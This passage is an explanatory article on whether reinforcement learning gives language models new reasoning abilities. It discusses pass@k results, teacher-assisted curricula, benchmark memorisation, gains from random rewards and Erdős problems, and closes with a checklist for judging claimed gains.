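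The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a search tool on 200 questions. They then tested it on three sets of 100 problems, with 64 attempts at each problem and up to five searches per attempt. The table shows how many problems each model solved at least once.

| Type of problem | Original model | Trained model | Newly solved | No longer solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics without searching | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
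| Two separate searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| A second search that depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

The paper treats the last row as evidence that training expanded the model's boundary, and its curves support that reading. With one attempt, the trained model scored slightly lower on these questions (33.5% compared with 36.3%), but it moved ahead at about four attempts and its lead then widened. Yue and colleagues found the opposite pattern.

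However, the difference is only a few questions. The training didn't involve mathematics, yet the trained model solved three mathematics problems that the original didn't and failed three that the original solved, apparently by chance. If gains and losses were equally likely, at least five of six changes would be gains about 11% of the time. Failing a question 64 times also doesn't show that the original model couldn't solve it. If it succeeded in 1% of its attempts, it would fail all 64 more than half the time.

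The researchers also used ordinary fine-tuning to train another copy of the model on expert demonstrations for the same 200 questions. This copy solved only 73 of the questions with dependent searches. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the fine-tuned copy missed, and missed one that the copy solved. Imitating the demonstrations seems to have damaged abilities that the model kept when it practised on its own attempts.

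The paper attributes the gain to reweighting, meaning the model already used the successful strategies occasionally and training made them more common. Any new ability came from the model's own attempts together with an answer key and the documents it found.

### A few solutions from a teacher

If the model never solves a problem, reinforcement learning has nothing to reward. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) address this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by using a teacher for a small number of such problems.

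Each round has three steps. First, the model attempts every training problem 256 times, to show which problems it solves easily, rarely or never. A teacher then writes worked solutions to 20 to 43 of the problems the model rarely or never solves, and the researchers fine-tune the model on these solutions. Finally, they train the model with reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. They ran three rounds with each of five models, so each model was fine-tuned on 60 to 103 teacher solutions in total.

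Average pass@256 across three sets of test problems rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with reinforcement learning alone. Cai and colleagues count 538 cases in which one of the original models failed a test problem in all 256 attempts. After training, the models solved 226 of these but failed 38 problems that they had solved before.

These figures may be unreliable because the paper reports some results inconsistently. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it lists 86 unsolved problems before training, but its pass@256 scores imply 53. It also gives 63.9% as the single-attempt score in one table and as the two-attempt score in another.

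Some of the starting scores are also implausibly low. Wen and colleagues used one of the five models to judge mathematical reasoning, yet here it solved only 15.2% of a set of competition problems on its first attempt and none of the 2024 AIME problems. The test settings probably hid much of its ability. If so, part of the gain may come from learning to work within those settings.

Even so, the direction of the result makes sense. After a few demonstrations, a model may solve a type of problem often enough for reinforcement learning to improve it further. The new ability then comes partly from the teacher, which the paper doesn't name, and partly from practice on the model's own attempts. Cai and colleagues did not test a model trained only on the teacher's solutions, so the two contributions are hard to separate.

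### Familiar test problems

A test can't measure new abilities if the model has already seen the test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B appears to have memorized much of MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 competition problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that, given 60% of the text of each problem, the model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them. Llama 3.1 8B could do this for only 3.8%.

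Familiar problems can distort a comparison between the original and trained models in either direction. If training makes a model more likely to recall an answer, the model may seem to have learned to reason better. But if the original model can recall the answer given enough attempts, pass@k counts the problem as already solvable and won't show a real improvement in reasoning.

### Gains from meaningless rewards

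Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Rewarding incorrect answers also produced large gains, according to the paper's project page. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so most of the improvement on this test can't have depended on it.

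Shao and colleagues trace the effect to a rule that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is a 20% relative increase, a token with a probability of 5% can rise only to 6%. A token at 90% never reaches the limit, because its probability would have to be 108%. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but the rule cuts off more of the increases for rare tokens, so behaviour that was already common becomes more common. In this model, one such behaviour was reasoning by writing code without running it. This happens to work well on these problems, and it rose from 65% of answers to over 90%.

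The same treatment often gave no gains with Llama 3 or OLMo-2, and according to *Checking the Checkers*, the gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME. That would make sense if the gains depended on test problems the model had already seen. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its own training data doesn't overlap with the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. But the model could still have seen the test problems, even if the practice problems were new to it. Other researchers calculate that the effect of the limit on updates is too small to explain the gains, and report gains in models outside the Qwen family. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and limits.

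In one experiment in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the string, even though neither version contained a real problem. The paper proposes random-reward training as a way to find out how well a model can do without feedback on correctness. A developer could use it as a control and credit a real reward only with the improvement beyond that level.

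A starting score that is too low can also exaggerate a gain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores reported in several papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official figures or standardized tests of the same models, and found discrepancies. They argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat the original model with a few worked examples in its prompt, which can be added without any training.

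### Open problems at the frontier

Open problems in mathematics avoid some of these difficulties. A model can't have memorised a solution that nobody has written, and it won't produce a long proof that a proof checker accepts by luck. AI systems' solutions to open problems posed by Paul Erdős are therefore strong evidence of ability, unless a solution already existed in some overlooked publication.

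A proof that is new to mathematics may not show that the model has a new ability, because the original model might have found the same proof in one attempt out of 10,000. Conversely, the small models that learned to add 100-digit numbers gained an ability that was new to them, although any calculator has it. Finding out whether training gave a model a new ability requires testing the original model with the same tools and number of attempts. Outsiders usually can't do this with the leading commercial models, because the developers don't release the earlier versions.

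The number of problems tried matters too. If a developer tries a system on 500 open problems and the system has a 2% chance of solving each, it should solve about ten. An earlier system with a 0.2% chance would probably have solved one or none. An observer who saw no solutions one year and ten the next would think that a new ability had appeared, when the success rate had risen from 0.2% to 2%. That could be an enormous practical advance, but it could also be sharpening. Developers who announce only their successes leave out the figures that would help to tell whether it is.

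A proven new ability would not by itself show that a model gained it by training on its own outputs. If the developer doesn't disclose what else changed between versions, such as the model's size, human data or tools, outsiders can learn almost nothing from the result about how much self-training contributed.

### A checklist for claimed gains

A claim that a self-training loop has made a model qualitatively more capable is more convincing when the researchers have done more of the following.

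- They compare the trained model with the exact model that entered the loop, and use prompts and answer lengths that let both do their best.
- They give both models the same amount of computing at test time, counting longer answers and tool use as well as attempts. They also compare the loop with an equally expensive alternative, such as training on human solutions or with random rewards.
- They use problems that neither model can have seen, with answers that are hard to guess, and check the reasoning where they can.
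- They make hundreds of attempts per problem, show pass@k for the whole range with its margin of error, and list the problems lost as well as those gained.
- They repeat the test after several rounds, so that a single jump doesn't pass for continuing improvement.
- They list everything that entered from outside, including the problems, answer keys, teacher solutions, search results and any decisions that people made during training.
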